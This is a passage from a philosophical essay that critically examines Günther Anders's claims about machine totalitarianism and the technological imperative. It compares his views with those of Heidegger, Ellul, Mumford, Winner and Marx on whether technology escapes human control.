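In a footnote to the fifth thesis, Anders writes that he avoids the word "totalitarian" because people mostly use it to congratulate themselves on living in a free country. They think of totalitarianism as a kind of politics, but he thinks it comes from machines, each of which by its nature tries to take over whatever it has not yet subjugated. He considers political totalitarianism, however horrible, only an effect and a variant of this. He concludes that the governments of the "free world" were not fighting totalitarianism, since they promoted the technology that produces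 it.

In the 1960 essay, Anders expresses the same idea through an image. The SA, the Nazi storm troopers, used to sing "and tomorrow the whole world", and Anders describes this as a refrain that the machines had composed long before. Mosshammer quotes a similar passage from Anders's essays on the nuclear threat, which says that the regimes of Hitler and Stalin were "no intermezzi" but fulfilled the real aim of the age.

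The United States had more cars and telephones in the 1930s than Germany or the Soviet Union, yet it did not become a dictatorship. Anders partly answers this objection elsewhere in volume 2. He grants that political programmes still differ profoundly between countries, and attributes this to the different conditions in which technology established its rule. He expects the differences to shrink and East and West to converge as that rule becomes firmer. But then technology doesn't explain why Germany and the Soviet Union became dictatorships first, and the explanation is probably political. In the same passage he asks, to his own dismay as a socialist, whether an economy without complete central planning might leave people a few more loopholes. If so, political and economic choices affect how far the apparatus extends.

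Anders had discussed the subject at greater length in *We Sons of Eichmann* (1964), an open letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The letter is about what Anders calls the monstrous, the murder of millions by factory methods, and whether it could happen again. Mosshammer finds two causes of the monstrous in the letter. People had become creatures of a technical world, and the effects of their actions had outgrown what they could imagine (the Promethean gap).

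In a sentence translated in Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism*, Anders locates the roots of the monstrous in the fact that "the whole world today is transforming into a machine". In such a world, people would have to serve as machine parts, raw material or waste, or would push others into these roles. The 1960 essay doesn't describe people as waste, since the machine there has a function for everybody. The idea of people as waste connects the world machine with mass murder, because if people matter only for their function, there is no reason to keep those who have none. Anders writes that once everybody is a mere element of the system, "the millenarian empire of technological totalitarianism" will have arrived. The phrase alludes to the Nazis' thousand-year Reich. He did not think that this empire had arrived in 1964.

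The letter makes a weaker claim than the 1969 footnote, and a more convincing one. According to the letter, technology makes mass murder possible and makes it easier to take part without feeling anything. As Mosshammer stresses, Anders did not excuse Adolf Eichmann, who intended the deaths he arranged. Anyone who tries and fails to picture the result of such work has been warned, but Eichmann used his failure as a justification. If politics were only an effect of machinery, it would be hard to say what he was guilty of.

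Political Theology Network also maintains that Anders was not a technological determinist, because he never excused human beings from responsibility and urged them to resist. This is true of the letter but much harder to reconcile with the 1960 essay, in which the single machine is certain to win.

### Why one machine and not several

Anders is right that a machine needs dependable surroundings, but those surroundings don't have to become part of the machine. A power station can keep a heap of coal and buy from several mines. A refrigerator will run on current from any company that keeps to the standard voltage. Both get what they need without merging into a larger machine. Anders knew this, since the petrol tank in his eighth thesis is a store like the coal heap.

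The argument also has a logical gap. Even if every machine belonged to some larger machine, there need not be one larger machine to which they all belong, just as every child has a mother but no woman is the mother of every child. The series M1, M2, M3 could just as well end in several large systems that trade with each other or fight. Anders answers that machines with conflicting demands must form a bloc, but this shows at most that everything would run more smoothly if they did. That doesn't mean they will merge, any more than it does for two hostile armies, which would also run more smoothly as one.

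The phrase "will to power" makes this gap harder to see, because it attributes the drive to merge to the machines. The people who run them have reasons both to connect them and to keep them separate. The utility at Turners Falls gained customers by linking up, while Boston's subway kept its own generators. During the blackout, the Long Island power company chose to leave the larger machine, cutting its connection to Consolidated Edison in an attempt to save itself, but it went dark anyway.

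The ninth thesis contradicts what Anders had written in 1960. If the merger can no longer fail, planners have nothing to decide about the best size of a machine. The ninth thesis also contradicts two others in the same 1969 essay. In the second, Anders calls the drive to expand insatiable, and in the fifth he expects a single machine unless a nuclear war comes first.

Anders already remarks in the 1960 essay that if all the parts depended on one another completely, any fault would paralyse the whole, so the total machine would work better if its parts kept some independence. A machine with reserves and separable sections could still be one machine, so the seventh and eighth theses are compatible with the idea of a total machine. The ninth is not, because if systems should stay below a certain size, there will have to be more than one of them.

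The two essays are easier to reconcile if Anders is mostly describing what will happen when nobody intervenes, and in the ninth thesis is advising how to intervene. That is a reasonable position, and the blackout may well have led him to it, since he says the blackout put the tendency he had described in a new and unexpected light. But this position implies that people can limit the merger, and he had said that every machine inevitably expands. He printed the two essays one after the other in volume 2 without resolving the contradiction.

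## "What can be made must be made"

Anders's third claim is that people must make whatever they can make and use whatever they have made. Philosophers call a rule of this kind the technological imperative. Anders sets it out in a few paragraphs of the 1979 introduction to volume 2, and his view of the bomb depends on it. If the claim is true, planners cannot follow the advice he gave after the blackout, because people who have to build everything feasible cannot choose the best size for a power grid.

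### From making to using

According to Anders, people now treat whatever is possible as compulsory, a belief he calls the *idée fixe* of the third industrial revolution. They get their duties from technology, which makes the moral demands of their ancestors look ridiculous. Once a product is technically possible, it is "in gestation", and nobody may abort it. So thousands of things come into the world that meet no need, not even an artificial one. Anders calls them odradeks, after a creature in a Franz Kafka story that looks like a spool of thread and has no apparent purpose.

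Anders then argues that people must also use what they have made, for the purpose they designed it for. He cites weapons as evidence, claiming that people have, without exception, produced every weapon they invented and used every weapon they produced. He turns this into a commandment: "You must not refrain from using that which can be used!"

Most nuclear weapons have never gone off, so Anders needs a broad sense of "use". He repeats his argument that having a weapon is already using it, because even an unfired weapon threatens and extorts. He adds that American dealers sell weapons on condition that the buyers do not attack anyone with them, and that Americans are indignant when the buyers do. Anders thinks no science fiction author could imagine anything more absurd. He explains that manufacturers no longer need customers to use products up, as long as customers replace them with new ones.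 This explanation is plausible, but it weakens his commandment, because a dealer who is content to let weapons sit in a depot until the next model arrives does not feel that anyone must use them.

### Weapons, computers and clones

Anders's first example of an odradek is the stock of weapons that can kill humanity many times over. Nobody can need to kill humanity twice, and killing it even once would leave no customers and no industry. But military planners wanted the surplus because they expected to lose many of their weapons in a surprise attack and wanted enough left to strike back. This reasoning may be mad, but it differs from building something merely because it is possible.

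His second example is the computer, which he says processes a thousand times more data in one second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours. He sees this as a new form of the Promethean gap. People already have the answers and look for questions to justify them. He compares humanity to a condemned man in the *Thousand and One Nights* who can save his life only by eating a hundred loaves of bread, except that we put the loaves in front of ourselves.

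The early history of computers does not support this. A note in *Fortune* introducing *Can we survive technology?* (1955), by the mathematician John von Neumann, mentions that he had created a computer that played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and also advanced meteorology. In a talk on defence, von Neumann recalled that the University of Pennsylvania built the first full-scale electronic computer for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories. Ballistics experts needed it for firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim. He estimated that the capacity of such machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, and he could hardly imagine working without them in some fields. These users had their questions before they had the computers. Anders also compares the wrong quantities, since a weather forecaster needs only the forecast, not the millions of intermediate figures. He has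 a better case when a manufacturer builds a faster machine and then looks for uses.

Anders fears that genetic engineers could clone existing individuals or make creatures of no known species. Either would treat human beings as raw material, in his view, even if the results were musical geniuses. He accepts artificial insemination for couples who cannot conceive otherwise, because it leads to a normal human being by an unusual route. He admits that he does not know whether anyone has already cloned a human being, but since the ruling slogan is that what can be made must be made, he regards the possibility as already a threat.

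### A duty or a forecast

In that last step, Anders moves from what people believe they ought to do to what they will do. The step is easy to miss because "must" can express a duty, as in "you must keep your promise", or a necessity, as in "everyone must die". Anders uses both senses when he writes that we "cannot or are not permitted to" refrain from producing what we can, and that whatever must be done is inevitable. But people often break promises they believe they should keep. They might also build everything feasible out of greed or curiosity, without any sense of duty.

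Evidence against the forecast that people will use whatever they have built therefore need not count against the duty. Austrian voters contradicted the forecast in 1978 when they refused to let a finished reactor start up, but Kreisky may have gone on believing that Austria needed reactors.

In 1978, the US Supreme Court kept a nearly complete dam in Tennessee out of operation because it would have wiped out a small species of fish. Lenk (1981), *Herausforderung der Ethik durch technologische Macht*, an essay on ethics and technological power, mentions the ruling. On Anders's account, everyone should have felt obliged to use the dam. The judges held that the law gave the fish's survival priority, which counts against a universal duty to use what exists. Congress then exempted the dam from the law, and its operators closed the gates in 1979, so Anders's forecast came true only because legislators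 voted for the exemption.

A forecast can also turn into something like a duty when people believe it. If a research director is sure that somebody will build a device anyway, refusing to build it looks pointless. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a line from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who write that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. This could explain why Anders found the two senses of "must" together so often. The forecast could also come true partly because people repeat it.

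### Poison gas

Critics had always cited poison gas as a counterexample to the claim that people use every weapon they produce. Anders replies in a footnote that gas is no exception, since it proved unusable in 1918 only because it endangered the user's own troops.

This is doubtful as history. The danger was real, and at Loos in 1915 the wind blew British chlorine back into the British trenches. But armies then put gas into shells and used more of it in 1918 than in any earlier year of the war. The Second World War is the harder case for Anders, because the main powers in Europe held large stocks of gas and never used them widely in battle.

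Even if Anders is right that gas is an exception because it endangers the troops who use it, his rule then covers only weapons that an army can use without too much danger to its own side. A hydrogen bomb is far more dangerous to its user than gas, because the enemy can answer with hydrogen bombs on the user's cities. The bomb would therefore be an exception too, and the rule would give no reason to expect a nuclear war. This defence weakens Anders's position more than the objection did, because he wanted the rule mainly for the bomb.

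Anders could instead have relied on his argument that having is using. Each side in the Second World War held gas partly to deter the other, so in this sense both used it. But then he would not have needed to explain why gas was unusable. The footnote makes sense only if "use" has its ordinary meaning there, while in the main text he counts a stored weapon as used.

With the wider meaning of "use", hardly anything could refute the claim, because almost any weapon counts as used as soon as an enemy knows about it. The few possible exceptions are secret weapons, which cannot threaten people who have never heard of them. For example, Germany produced thousands of tons of the nerve agent tabun during the Second World War but did not use it in battle, and the Allies did not take it into account until they captured the stock in 1945.

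The wider meaning of "use" also makes the claim harmless, because if possession counts as use, governments can fulfil the commandment to use their missiles by leaving them in their silos. Anders's conclusion that humanity is producing its own destruction depends on people using the bomb in the ordinary sense, by exploding it over cities. The United States did that twice in 1945, but no one has ever used a hydrogen bomb in war. Anders is right that weapons have effects before anyone fires them, but it does not follow that somebody will fire them.

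### Von Neumann, Oppenheimer and others

Several people made similar statements before and after Anders, but few meant quite what he did. Von Neumann's *Fortune* essay discusses control of the climate. Someone could spread a very thin layer of coloured matter on polar ice so that it reflected less sunlight and melted, at a cost comparable to building a railway system. He remarks that what could be done is "no index to what should be done", and that making a new ice age to annoy others is not necessarily a rational programme. A few pages later, however, he warns that people will exploit such possibilities once they become actual.

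He argues that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Governments that try to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. A ban on invention would also have to be worldwide, because each country would gain by breaking it, and an authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved the world's political problems. His final reason, which he considers the most important, is that such a ban would go against the whole ethos of the industrial age. These reasons have little to do with duty, but the last brings him close to Anders, because it rests his forecast partly on what people in that age believe.

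Von Neumann expected intervention in the climate within a few decades, on a scale "difficult to imagine at present". People have since warmed the climate a good deal by burning coal and oil, an effect he also describes, but nobody has blackened the polar ice to change the weather. His forecast may still come true, as he set no final date. He did not think people were helpless, and put his hope in a long series of small, correct decisions. He also warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong.

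On 13 April 1954 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, testified at the hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance. "When you see something that is technically sweet," he said, "you go ahead and do it", and people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success (Polenberg, ed., *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). He was describing a temptation for scientists, and it doesn't extend to everything feasible, because many feasible things are clumsy or dull. In 1949, when the available design for a hydrogen bomb was poor, Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. He found the 1951 design sweet, but President Truman had ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, so the later design's appeal cannot explain the decision to build the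 bomb.

Hasan Ozbekhan, a specialist in planning, wrote about this duty in his 1968 essay *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. The title reverses a principle that philosophers associate with Kant, that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Ozbekhan calls his title "almost a riddle" and does not recommend the reversed principle. He wants planners to establish their norms first and then use them to judge what is feasible, so that policy no longer depends on expediency. The reversed principle also fails as logic, because anyone who can build a reactor can usually also leave it unbuilt, and if "can" implied "ought", that person would have a duty to do both. Those who believe in the technological imperative therefore need a further reason to prefer making to refraining, such as profit, prestige or fear of a rival.

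Writers often credit the physicist Dennis Gabor, the inventor of holography, with the rule that what can be made will be made. In that form the rule is a forecast, and it fits poorly with a passage of Gabor's in TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it*, where he says that nobody can predict the future but people can invent "futures". In his view, inventions keep enlarging the range of what might happen, for good or evil. If so, people cannot realise every possibility, since some futures exclude others. Lenk attributes to him a principle from the late 1960s that planners should leave coming generations as much freedom to decide as possible. This norm would count against making some feasible things, especially those nobody could undo.

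In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the forecast as a conditional, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. If scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom notes that the condition may fail, for instance if a catastrophe ends all research. Even if it holds, he thinks it matters who develops a technology, when, and in what circumstances. The conjecture is much weaker than Anders's claim because it covers only important capabilities, not every odradek, and leaves open whether anyone will use them. But it has no deadline, so a missing capability cannot refute it while research continues.

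### A version that events could refute

The lack of a deadline matters in practice because a forecast can look false for a long time and still come true. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly used the picture phone to distinguish two senses in which a technology can be inevitable. In the weaker sense, somebody only has to build it once, and Kelly thinks this is true of almost anything because some tinkerer will eventually put it together. In the stronger sense, it has to become common. When Kelly wrote, the picture phone had existed for decades without becoming the standard way to communicate. Video calls have since become ordinary.

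Anders's forecast can be refuted if its terms are fixed in advance. For example, it could say that if engineers agree a device would work, and at least one government or company can afford it, somebody will build it within thirty years, and somebody will use it for its intended purpose within another thirty. "Use" must have its ordinary meaning, so a weapon in storage does not count. Engineers must also decide whether the device is feasible before anyone knows if it will exist, or the forecast's defenders could call every unbuilt device infeasible. The thirty-year limit is arbitrary, but any fixed limit will do.

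A single clear exception would refute this version, as it would refute Anders's own statement about weapons. Testing a milder claim, that people build and use most of what they can, would require a count. That count would be biased in the claim's favour, because devices that exist end up in museums and patent files, while an idea that an engineer dropped after a week usually leaves no trace.

Testing whether people feel a duty to make whatever can be made requires other evidence, such as committee minutes and the arguments people use to get funding. Such a duty could mean that those who are able to build something treat its feasibility as reason enough, and expect anyone who objects to justify the objection. Oppenheimer's testimony supports this, but the advice he gave in 1949 counts against it. Another of Anders's footnotes also counts against it. In it, he accuses the lobby for American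 heavy industry of producing false statistics about Soviet weapons to create demand for its own, which would have been unnecessary if officials had already believed that what can be made must be made.

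## Heidegger, Ellul and Winner on autonomous technology

If people feel no general duty to make whatever they can, something else must explain why so many thoughtful people have believed that technology develops outside human control. Winner (1977), an American political theorist, collects their statements in *Autonomous Technology* and uses the title phrase for all such views. The physicist Werner Heisenberg thought that technical civilisation had passed far beyond human control and resembled a biological process. The biologist René Dubos wrote that technology cannot escape human control in theory, but in practice follows an essentially independent course. Winner admits that the idea seems bizarre, since people design, build and operate every machine.

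### Heidegger and the river as stock

Heidegger's 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology* starts from two statements that everyone accepts, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. He agrees that both are correct, even for a jet aircraft, but thinks they leave out what is new about modern technology, which is how things appear to the people who live with it.

Heidegger's best example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years and left the river as it was. A hydroelectric plant dams the river to turn turbines, which drive machines that feed electricity into a network of cables. The power station has made the river a supplier of water power. Heidegger says that even as a river in a landscape, the Rhine is now only something for tour groups to inspect, on visits ordered by the holiday industry. A windmill also uses nature, but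 it takes the wind as it comes and does not store the energy, whereas coal is stockpiled until somebody wants its heat.

Heidegger calls things in this condition *Bestand*, usually translated as "standing-reserve", though the ordinary German word means stock, as in a warehouse. An airliner on the runway is stock because every part has to be ready for take-off. He sees people approaching the same condition in talk of human resources or of the supply of patients for a clinic, though they never become mere stock, because they also do the ordering. He calls this whole way in which things show up *Ge-stell*, or "enframing".

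Heidegger's most puzzling claim is that enframing is "no merely human doing". People build dams, but nobody decided that rivers should appear as water power, and an engineer who compares two sites for a dam already sees the river that way. Language is similar in that people do all the speaking, but nobody chose the language they grew up thinking in. Heidegger himself uses the example of Plato, who understood things in the light of unchanging Ideas. In Heidegger's account, Plato did not make things show themselves this way, but only responded to it.

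On this point Anders stayed close to his former teacher. His 1960 formula *esse = capi* describes a world in which only what a machine can seize counts as existing, which is nearly the same thought as Heidegger's. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* quotes an even closer formula from volume 2, that "being is being-raw-material". Anders's shepherds of products have a counterpart in *The Turning*, where Heidegger (1977) writes that technology only seems to be a means in human hands, while in fact people have to lend technology a hand.

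Heidegger and Anders disagree about the danger of technology. Heidegger says that it already threatens people's ability to encounter things as anything other than stock, and that this threat comes before any from lethal machines. For Anders the threat was a lethal machine, the hydrogen bomb, and he thought a philosopher who ranked it second had missed the main event of the century. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* reports that Anders had long accused Heidegger, his teacher, of being "pseudo-concrete". In a 1948 essay he complained that the human being Heidegger describes uses tools but never seems to be hungry or to work in a factory.

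Anders and Heidegger also disagree about history. Anders thinks technology took over a position that others had held before it. Heidegger thinks history was never simply what people accomplish, because each age receives its way of seeing things and acts within it. In his view, humans never held the position of subject alone, so they cannot have lost it in 1945, and technology has not gained it. Heidegger calls the machine "completely unautonomous" and says there is "no demonry of technology".

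Heidegger's account explains well why it is misleading to call technology neutral, but it is hard to test, because any dam will seem to confirm it and no river could be evidence against it. One of his own examples also suggests a simpler explanation, the price of timber. He describes a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but is now under the command of "profit-making in the lumber industry", whether he knows it or not. The industry needs cellulose for paper, and publishers need the paper for newspapers and magazines.

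### Ellul and the most efficient method

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, wrote about *la technique*, which he defines, in a passage Winner quotes, as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. It includes filing systems and advertising campaigns as well as turbines. In *The Technological Society* (1954), Ellul attributes several characteristics to modern technique, and four of them support his argument that it has escaped control: automatism, self-augmentation, the linking of techniques and autonomy.

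Automatism means that the results of competing methods in effect determine which one is used. Suppose a hospital laundry compares two processes and finds that one cleans more sheets for the same money. The manager then has nothing left to decide. Ellul concludes, in a passage that Winner quotes, that a human being is only "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques", and that a machine could do the same job.

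One objection is that the figures depend on what the laundry measures. The cheaper process may use more water or injure more workers, and somebody has to decide whether that matters. Ellul's answer, as Winner reports it, is that people still talk about happiness, liberty and justice but no longer have any definite idea of what these require, so the words do not guide their choices. People choose by what can be measured because they have no other standard. That is often true of laundries, but less true of the Austrian reactor, which voters rejected although it was finished and ready to produce electricity.

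Ellul used "self-augmentation" to mean that technique grows through countless small improvements by people who have no common plan. He thought that this growth is irreversible within a civilisation, and that it accelerates because a new technique can combine with any of the existing ones. The number of possible pairs does grow faster than the number of techniques, since ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. Most of these pairs are useless, but people can come across the useful ones without planning to.

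The linking of techniques means that one technique creates the need for the next. Winner illustrates this with the historian David Landes's description of the industrial revolution, when spinning machines helped lead to the railway, although nobody who installed them was trying to bring it about. Textile machines needed energy, so mill owners wanted coal and steam engines. Engines and machines were made of iron, and making iron took more coal and more power. Steam also made factory cities possible, which needed iron for their mills, water pipes and sewers. The need to move raw materials into these cities and finished goods out created an opening for the railway and the steamship, which used still more iron and coal and gave the mills a larger market.

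The example shows that one technique can create a strong need for another without determining which one people will adopt. The mills needed transport, but not necessarily railways. British canals had been carrying coal for decades before the first steam railway.

Ellul concludes that technique has become autonomous and that, as a result, "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." Winner points out that Ellul still describes people as desiring, thinking and deciding at every step, even though this conclusion makes technique sound like an agent. Ellul even says that technique advances only by satisfying social needs, but he denies that these needs are still independent, because people have adapted their wishes to the methods available.

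Ellul, in *The Technological System* (1977), treats technology as an environment and a system. He thinks this system lacks feedback, meaning that it does not correct itself at the source, as a thermostat does when it turns down the heating in a room that is too warm. When a technique does harm, in his view, people leave it in place and add another to deal with the damage. The response to the 1965 blackout partly supports his view, because the Federal Power Commission recommended stronger connections after a failure of connected networks. But its investigators also traced the failure to the setting of one relay, which is the kind of source that Ellul says the system never gets back to.

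Ellul anticipated Anders on power grids. Winner quotes him as saying that separate electrical networks cannot stay independent for long, because independence is expensive and awkward, and that all technical men demand interconnection. Anders reached the same conclusion in 1969 from the "will to power" of machines. Ellul's version is better because he gives a reason for interconnection and identifies the people who have that reason. He also says that only the state can coordinate all the separate organisations, so he expects the result to be a central state power, whereas Anders expects a machine.

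Whether Anders had read Ellul is unclear. He had lived in Paris and could have read the French edition, but *The Technological Society* appeared only two years before his own first volume, and both men could have drawn on the same experiences. Both certainly held that the possible becomes compulsory. In the English edition of 1964, Ellul cites the French politician Jacques Soustelle, who said of the atomic bomb that since it was possible, it was necessary. This idea fits badly with Ellul's automatism. If people always take the most efficient method, most of what is possible is never done. On Ellul's account, Anders's odradeks, the products that meet no need, should not exist.

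### Mumford's machine made of people

Lewis Mumford developed his idea of the megamachine in *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970. He held that the first great machine had human parts. The Egyptians built the pyramids with simple tools such as ramps, ropes and sledges, but they organised thousands of labourers into gangs with fixed tasks, under overseers and scribes who passed on the king's orders. This workforce operated with the precision of a machine. Later inventors replaced many of the human parts with metal ones, and Mumford thought that modern states had rebuilt the megamachine on a larger scale.

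Anders called a business enterprise an apparatus in 1960, so he cannot have taken the idea from Mumford's volumes. It is unclear whether he read them later. The two men put cause and effect in opposite orders. Anders thinks that machines are totalitarian by nature and that this causes political totalitarianism. Mumford starts with a king who wants power and finds a way to use people as parts of a machine. The pyramids are awkward for Anders because they suggest that rulers could organise a whole society as a machine without modern technology. He could reply that organisations are also machines in his sense, but then the drive to expand may come from the people who command them.

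In a passage Winner quotes, Mumford blamed "cupidity, power-hunger, overweening pride" for leading Western peoples to abandon their crafts for giant systems. Mumford thought they had always been able to choose small-scale tools instead, and still could if they went through something like a religious conversion. Winner doubts both the explanation and the remedy. He argues that the urge toward unlimited technical growth can hardly be part of human nature, since many societies have lived without it, and that the world that supported the old crafts has gone.

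### How Winner loses control without an opponent

Winner takes a good deal from Ellul and Mumford, but he wants to explain the loss of control without an "occult force". His clearest case comes from a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region of Finland for fishing trips. The Skolt Sámi, who lived by herding reindeer with skis and dog sleds, saw its advantages and bought their own. They could round up the reindeer in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals used to people.

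The reindeer went wild again, and their numbers fell, possibly because the mechanised round-ups put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run snowmobiles, so they sold their animals and gave up herding. A society that had been highly equal very quickly split into winners and losers. The Skolts had good reasons for choosing the snowmobile, but they did not choose these consequences.

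Winner calls such a process technological drift. People introduce many innovations for narrow purposes, and these interact in ways no one foresees or steers. He thinks people seldom try to prevent side effects because they count on unplanned benefits, and in that sense the consequences are "not *not* intended" rather than mere bad luck. For example, families had lived with television for almost thirty years before researchers seriously studied its effects on children.

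Drift is a real loss of control, and the snowmobile caused it without having a will of its own. But drift is not unique to technology. Winner himself quotes the Athenian lawgiver Solon, who warned that nobody can tell how an action will end once it has begun. People who start a war or a new religion can lose control of it just as thoroughly.

Winner's version of the technological imperative is more specific than Anders's rule that people must make whatever they can. In Winner's version, people who have come to rely on a technology must supply what it needs to work. There was no shortage of hearts, for example, until surgeons learned to transplant them. A country that runs its homes and hospitals on electricity must find fuel, build power stations and maintain the lines, and anyone who objects will seem foolish or malicious. The imperative applies only after people have adopted a technology,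 but by then it can be very strong, and they often did not know all the requirements when they chose.

The condition also shows where people still have room to act. They may need electricity without needing as much of it as the power companies forecast. Winner discusses this as reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, tests meant to check what American pupils had learned began to determine what schools taught. Schools prepared pupils for multiple-choice tests that a computer could mark. These tests could not measure writing, and one official of the testing organisation feared that teachers would stop requiring it.

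Large organisations do this on a larger scale. After the moon landings NASA had an enormous staff and no comparable task, so it proposed a space shuttle, flights to the planets and colonies in space. Winner says the basic argument for every project was that the team must not break up. Power companies spent millions on advertising luxury electrical appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis, and so helped to create the need they then said they had to meet.

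Where Winner writes here that a "system" decides or seeks something, he explains that he means a large body of people and equipment, with the people "fully present, acting, and thinking". The wording resembles Anders's habit of writing that technology demands things, but one can replace the system in each of Winner's examples with NASA's managers or the directors of a power company without changing the meaning. They have jobs and contracts to protect, which the cities where they work also depend on.

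This gives Winner a reason to doubt that everything will end up in one machine. As organisations grow, they gain the power to resist being absorbed. He therefore expects several large systems that make demands on the state, and thinks Ellul was wrong to predict that the state would control them all. Several such systems are a more plausible end to Anders's series of ever larger machines than the single apparatus Anders inferred.

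### One word for too many things

Critics object that all these theories treat "technology" as one thing, and that if no such single thing exists, it cannot be the subject of history. A bicycle, a tax form and a hydrogen bomb have little in common, and what is true of one may be false of the others. Anders's argument about the bomb, for instance, does not apply to refrigerators.

Winner shows that the meaning of the word "technology" has broadened. In an American dictionary of 1909, it meant the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961, the same publisher defined it as all the means a people uses to provide itself with material objects, and even that soon seemed too narrow. Winner remarks that a word which can mean anything "threatens to mean nothing".

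Ellul groups the tax form with the turbine because people arrived at both by looking for the most efficient method, and because neither works without many other techniques. This is a reasonable way to form a concept, but it leaves out things that people make for beauty or show, and Ellul tends to explain away whatever does not fit. He treats planning and public opinion, which might restrain technique, as products of it. Winner says that readers refute Ellul's book in dozens of ways and then lose sleep over it. He declines to follow Ellul in treating technique as a single phenomenon or in making unfalsifiable arguments.

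Winner takes the vagueness of the word "technology" as a sign that public language has not kept up with what people have built. He therefore divides the subject into apparatus (by which he means only physical devices), technique, organisation and networks, and he makes his strongest claims about large, closely connected systems. This is the better response to the vagueness, because one can check whether a given power company or space agency behaves as he says. But a theory of large systems is not a theory of technology as such, which is what Anders wanted most, and it invites the detailed study of particular devices that social constructivists later took up.

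The objection does not fully apply to Heidegger, who locates the unity of technology in how things appear to people and says explicitly that enframing is not a feature shared by turbines, radio transmitters and cyclotrons. The example of the bicycle therefore does not count against him, but his approach also leaves him with very little to say about any particular machine.

### Whether people can still refuse

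| | Is technology an agent? | Does it form one system? | Can people refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anders | He often writes as if it were, but his examples show people giving way | Yes, or it soon will | Very unlikely together, though they should try |
| Heidegger | No | One way of seeing things, not one machine | Not by action alone; reflection and art may prepare a change |
| Ellul | It follows its own laws, but people carry them out | Yes, with the state as coordinator | Hardly as a society; individuals can resist |
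| Mumford | No, rulers and their wish for power drive it | Giant systems, with small-scale crafts as the alternative | Yes, after a change of heart |
| Winner | No | Several large systems that resist a single centre | Yes, but at a high cost |

None of the five thinks that an individual can opt out by leaving a device switched off. Heidegger comes closest to saying that no action helps. He calls enframing "never a fate that compels" and hopes for a free relation to technology, but he also says that human activity can never directly counter the danger. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* argues that Ellul's work as a whole has a message of freedom and hope, and that he was not merely a prophet of doom. The freedom Ellul offers belongs to the defiant individual, and Winner finds it small compared with what such a person would have to overcome.

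Winner calls his own proposal epistemological Luddism, after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s. People would deliberately disconnect a troublesome system for a while to learn what it does for them and how it affects them. They could then decide whether to rebuild it differently. He prefers new systems that non-experts can understand, that people can alter later, and that do not make their users too dependent. The blackout of 1965, from which Anders drew his advice about reserves, was an involuntary experiment of this sort.

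All these theories can also serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Hitler had been the first to use technology to multiply crime. At his trial in Nuremberg he had warned that nothing could stop technology from completing its work of destruction. Winner rejects the excuse but finds it revealing that so many readers accepted it. He also quotes the economist Seymour Melman, who studied the American arms industry. Melman wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men," and thought it self-defeating to regard people as captives of their weapons.

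Winner grants that such criticism makes a great deal of sense, but holds that the people in control will take roughly the same steps to maintain and extend the large systems, whatever their class or interests. If Melman is right, it should make a considerable difference who those people are.

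## Capital, states and social groups as the real makers of history

Most Marxists would agree with Melman that nobody is a captive of machines. But they do not simply blame the owners, because they think capital drives the owners as well. On this view, Anders was right that a process runs on without anyone steering it, but he called that process technology when it is capital.

### Money that has to grow

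In *Capital* (1867), Marx compares two ways of using money. A weaver sells linen for £2 in order to buy a family Bible, and once he has it he can stop. A merchant buys cotton for £100 in order to resell it for £110. He started with money and ends up with more money, so he has as much reason to begin again with £110 as he had with £100, and the business is never complete.

In the merchant's case, value changes from money to cotton and back to money, and it grows along the way. Marx calls it an "automatic subject" because it seems to keep itself going through these changes. The merchant supplies the consciousness and the will, but as long as he acts as a capitalist, his only aim is to increase the sum. If he decides that he has enough, his rivals take his customers. So capital has a goal of a sort, its own growth, which technology seemed to lack as a candidate for the subject of history. People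 bring this growth about while pursuing their own ends, much as Caesar served Hegel's spirit.

Anders's expanding machines behave in much the same way. Each merger prepares the next, without end. In his letter to Klaus Eichmann he used Marx's vocabulary, writing that the machines' hunger for accumulation cannot be satisfied. Dries (2018), in *Günther Anders aktuell*, likens technology in Anders to capital in Marx, since both are driven and yet independent. Dries also points out that the word "automatic" already comes from machinery, so Marx was describing capital as if it were a machine a century before Anders made the comparison.

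A Marxist would say that only Marx's description explains anything. A company that owns one generator can earn more with two, but the generator itself has no use for another. The utility at Turners Falls, with its surplus power to sell, fits this explanation better than it fits a "will to power" of machines.

Marx also considered whether the machine could be the subject. He took two descriptions of the factory from Andrew Ure, a Scottish admirer of the factory system. In one, workers of many kinds tend a system of machines, while in the other, the factory is a vast automaton and the workers are its organs. Marx thought the first description could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, but the second was characteristic of its use by capital. On this view, the automaton is the subject only where its owners run it for profit, so people could end its role as subject and keep the machines.

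### Fuchs and Dawsey

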